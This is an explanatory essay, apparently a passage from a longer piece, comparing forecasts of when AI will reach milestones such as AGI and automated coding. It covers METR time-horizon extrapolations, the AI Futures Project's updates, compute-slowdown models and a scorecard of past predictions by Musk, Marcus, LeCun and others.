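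Forecasters also have to predict what the panel will agree on, and that agreement could come later than the technology. An earlier question similarly had people predict what other people would conclude. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of that question after the writer titotal pointed out an error involving this framing.

The panel expects large effects even without AGI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the chance they gave to AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians. The rest may mean that many experts think AI could transform society while still failing at some professional work, or that they did not check their answers against each other.

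The panel's short-term forecasts can already be checked. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In its notes, METR gives about four hours for the same model, which would exceed both forecasts.

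Experts also gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond Mythos Preview's result, so it would take about six months if the 80% horizon doubled every four months, as the 50% horizon recently has. The panel was therefore probably too cautious about this benchmark. Its AGI date isn't necessarily as far off, because the definition of AGI covers every kind of office work, not just the software tasks in the benchmark.

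### Different milestones, different dates

The earliest detailed dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had been surprised by how quickly coding agents were improving.

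In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update also cite his date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Milestone | Forecaster, and when | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
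| AI can replace a leading company's programmers | Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | mid-2028 |
| AI can replace a leading company's programmers | Lifland, spring 2026 | mid-2030 |
| AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2028 |
| Full automation of AI research | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | end of 2028 |
| AGI as defined on Metaculus | Metaculus users, September 2026 | February 2033 |
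| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Nearly all non-physical professional tasks | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. For example, a company could stop needing programmers while still needing its lawyers, managers and electricians. But Kokotajlo's standard of matching top experts is in one way stricter than the panel's 90th-percentile standard, and his date is still more than 20 years earlier. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress, especially about whether AI that does AI research will speed up everything else.

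The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so its dates are earlier than they would be in a forecast of what will actually happen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also moved towards earlier dates, raising the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but remained less confident than Kokotajlo.

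Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios for 2030 that range from a stall, through slower or continued progress, to an acceleration that produces systems able to match people at most cognitive work. They consider the whole range plausible and do not commit to a date for such systems. This is less useful for planning than a probability, but it fits how widely the forecasts differ.

### How to extend a trend

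Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. A working month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching that horizon would take 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach it in mid-2027.

The table repeats the calculation for longer targets and shows what happens if growth in time horizons falls to half its present rate, either immediately or in April 2028.

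| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | Present rate continues | Halves in April 2028 | Halves immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | mid-2027 | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year | 7.0 | August 2028 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | September 2029 | early 2031 | early 2033 |

A slowdown in 2028 does not delay the first target but delays the last by well over a year, because more of the growth needed to reach a harder target happens at the slower rate. The dates depend on the assumptions that the trend continues far beyond any task METR has timed and that a ten-year task is just a longer version of a one-day task.

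To connect horizons with compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model with two parts. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithms become more efficient at a rate set by the compute available for experiments, with an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. From 2019 to 2025 both compute and horizons grew at steady exponential rates. Given the model, this implies that

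growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. Plotted on logarithmic axes, horizon against compute was close to a straight line that flattened slightly at the top, and ten times the training compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. Because they tested only two families, they don't treat the evidence as decisive.

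OpenAI's spending forecast implies that its compute will keep growing at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A projection based on that forecast has AI completing one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the tasks AI can complete that reliably are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth to one month has to happen after the slowdown.

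Accounting for human researchers as well as compute changed the result little, since halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But when Whitfill and colleagues let returns to compute diminish, to reflect the flattening at the top, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on a slight bend in a line drawn through two families of models.

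The model also assumed a doubling time of seven months, but the recent doubling time is about four. Public data show no comparable jump in the growth of compute, although under the model the two should move together. Reasoning methods or AI's help with research could account for the difference, and the model by design leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more hardware. The 2029 and 2033 dates now look late. The finding that slower compute growth delays the hardest targets most is more likely to hold, because it applies whenever compute remains an important input.

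### Extending something other than time horizons

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now puts more weight on a different trend, how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the speed-up will be 20 when AI can replace the programmers.

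The part of the speed-up above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 when counted from August 2026. If the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to early 2030. If the doubling time stays at five months but the present speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

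Both main inputs are weak. A controlled study by METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average speed-up reported in an Anthropic staff survey was 4, and Kokotajlo suspects employees overestimate it. His growth rate comes partly from the same surveys.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that however much AI speeds up programmers, this doesn't show that it can work without them. A reply argued that AI is taking over more of the work step by step, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing everything. That is plausible for writing code but less so for deciding what the code should do, which people may keep doing long after the rest is automated.

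The group also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen the result of the simple speed-up calculation before he settled on his inputs. A third member of the group thought the model's forecast was too confident and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

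These forecasts have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Within months, the group was moving its dates earlier again. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but changes of several years in under a year suggest that each date is uncertain by at least that much.

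### The record so far

Advocates of rapid progress have made many predictions with specific dates. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AGI could come "as early as 2026". Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which an author at Redwood Research considered about 6% likely.

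Sceptics have more often predicted what won't happen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In January 2025 LeCun said that within about five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system.

| Prediction | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will achieve little and stay weak at abstract reasoning | nost, 2021 | missed |
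| Deep learning is hitting a wall | Marcus, 2022 | too vague |
| Even odds of AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, after 27 years | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | missed: it took three years |
| AI vastly smarter than humans by mid-2025 | Musk, 2020 | missed |
| AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Musk, 2024 | missed |
| Gigawatt-scale AI clusters around 2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | met |
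| AGI by 2027 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | pending |
| Language models no longer central by early 2030 | LeCun, 2025 | pending |
| No human-level AI from scaling up language models alone | LeCun, 2025 | too vague |
| AGI could come as early as 2026 | Amodei, 2025 | too vague |
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic | pending |
| Progress slows in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning gets expensive | forum post, early 2026 | pending |

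The mathematics forecast is the clearest example of too much caution. Respondents in the same survey gave AI even odds of proving theorems worthy of a top journal within 22 years, and that also took about three. People guided some of the AI's work, but that hardly excuses so large an error. Even odds allow for early success, so a single case can't prove the forecast unreasonable, but it does show that experts in a field can badly misjudge how soon a specific problem will be solved.

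Marcus's title is hard to score because it's unclear what would stop. He was wrong if he meant that AI would cease to improve, but the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 gives him some support if he meant that larger pretraining runs would bring diminishing returns. His later bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage is much easier to judge, because it is about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

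LeCun's 2025 prediction has a date but no rule for judging whether it came true. The strongest systems of late 2026 are still built around language models, so the trend so far is against him. But he defines a pure language model so narrowly that he could claim success even if no one replaces the technology.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about threefold a year. Compute grew faster than that at least until early 2025, and his figure for efficiency is within the range of published estimates. He also expected clusters of around one gigawatt, costing tens of billions of dollars, by about 2026, and Anthropic's campus in Indiana closely matches that. He was right about these inputs, but his claim about AGI depends on what capabilities they produce, and its deadline is still a year away.

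*AI 2027* is one of the few published forecasts specific enough to grade as events unfold. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. It counts as correct the predictions that coding would be automated in early 2026 and that China would be about six months behind. It counts as wrong the prediction that China would by now have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority. The project is grading its own forecast, however, and it dropped some older predictions from the latest version.

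According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks predictions that AI will soon hit a wall have a terrible record, and that AI has overcome every named barrier within a couple of years. He considers the need for huge amounts of data the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where developers can generate plenty of it. He is largely right about mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, but he overstates the case by saying "every". Weak vision and unreliable performance on long tasks have lasted for years, though both have improved.

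These cases are too few to show which side forecasts better. Someone guessing five yes-or-no predictions by coin flip would get at least four right about 19% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because one surprise in mathematics produced two misses in the 2023 survey. People also tend to remember bold predictions and forget cautious ones, which makes both camps look worse than they are. The misses still show a limited but informative pattern, in which cautious forecasters underestimated the speed of progress on problems with checkable answers and Musk overestimated the speed of progress toward systems that could do everything.

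Even the next important deadline, the end of 2028, will give little reason to trust one of these two forecasters over the other about the 2030s. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then, and the author at Redwood Research gives just under 30%. Kokotajlo will have assigned about 1.7 times as much probability to the outcome if it happens, and the Redwood author about 1.4 times as much if it doesn't.
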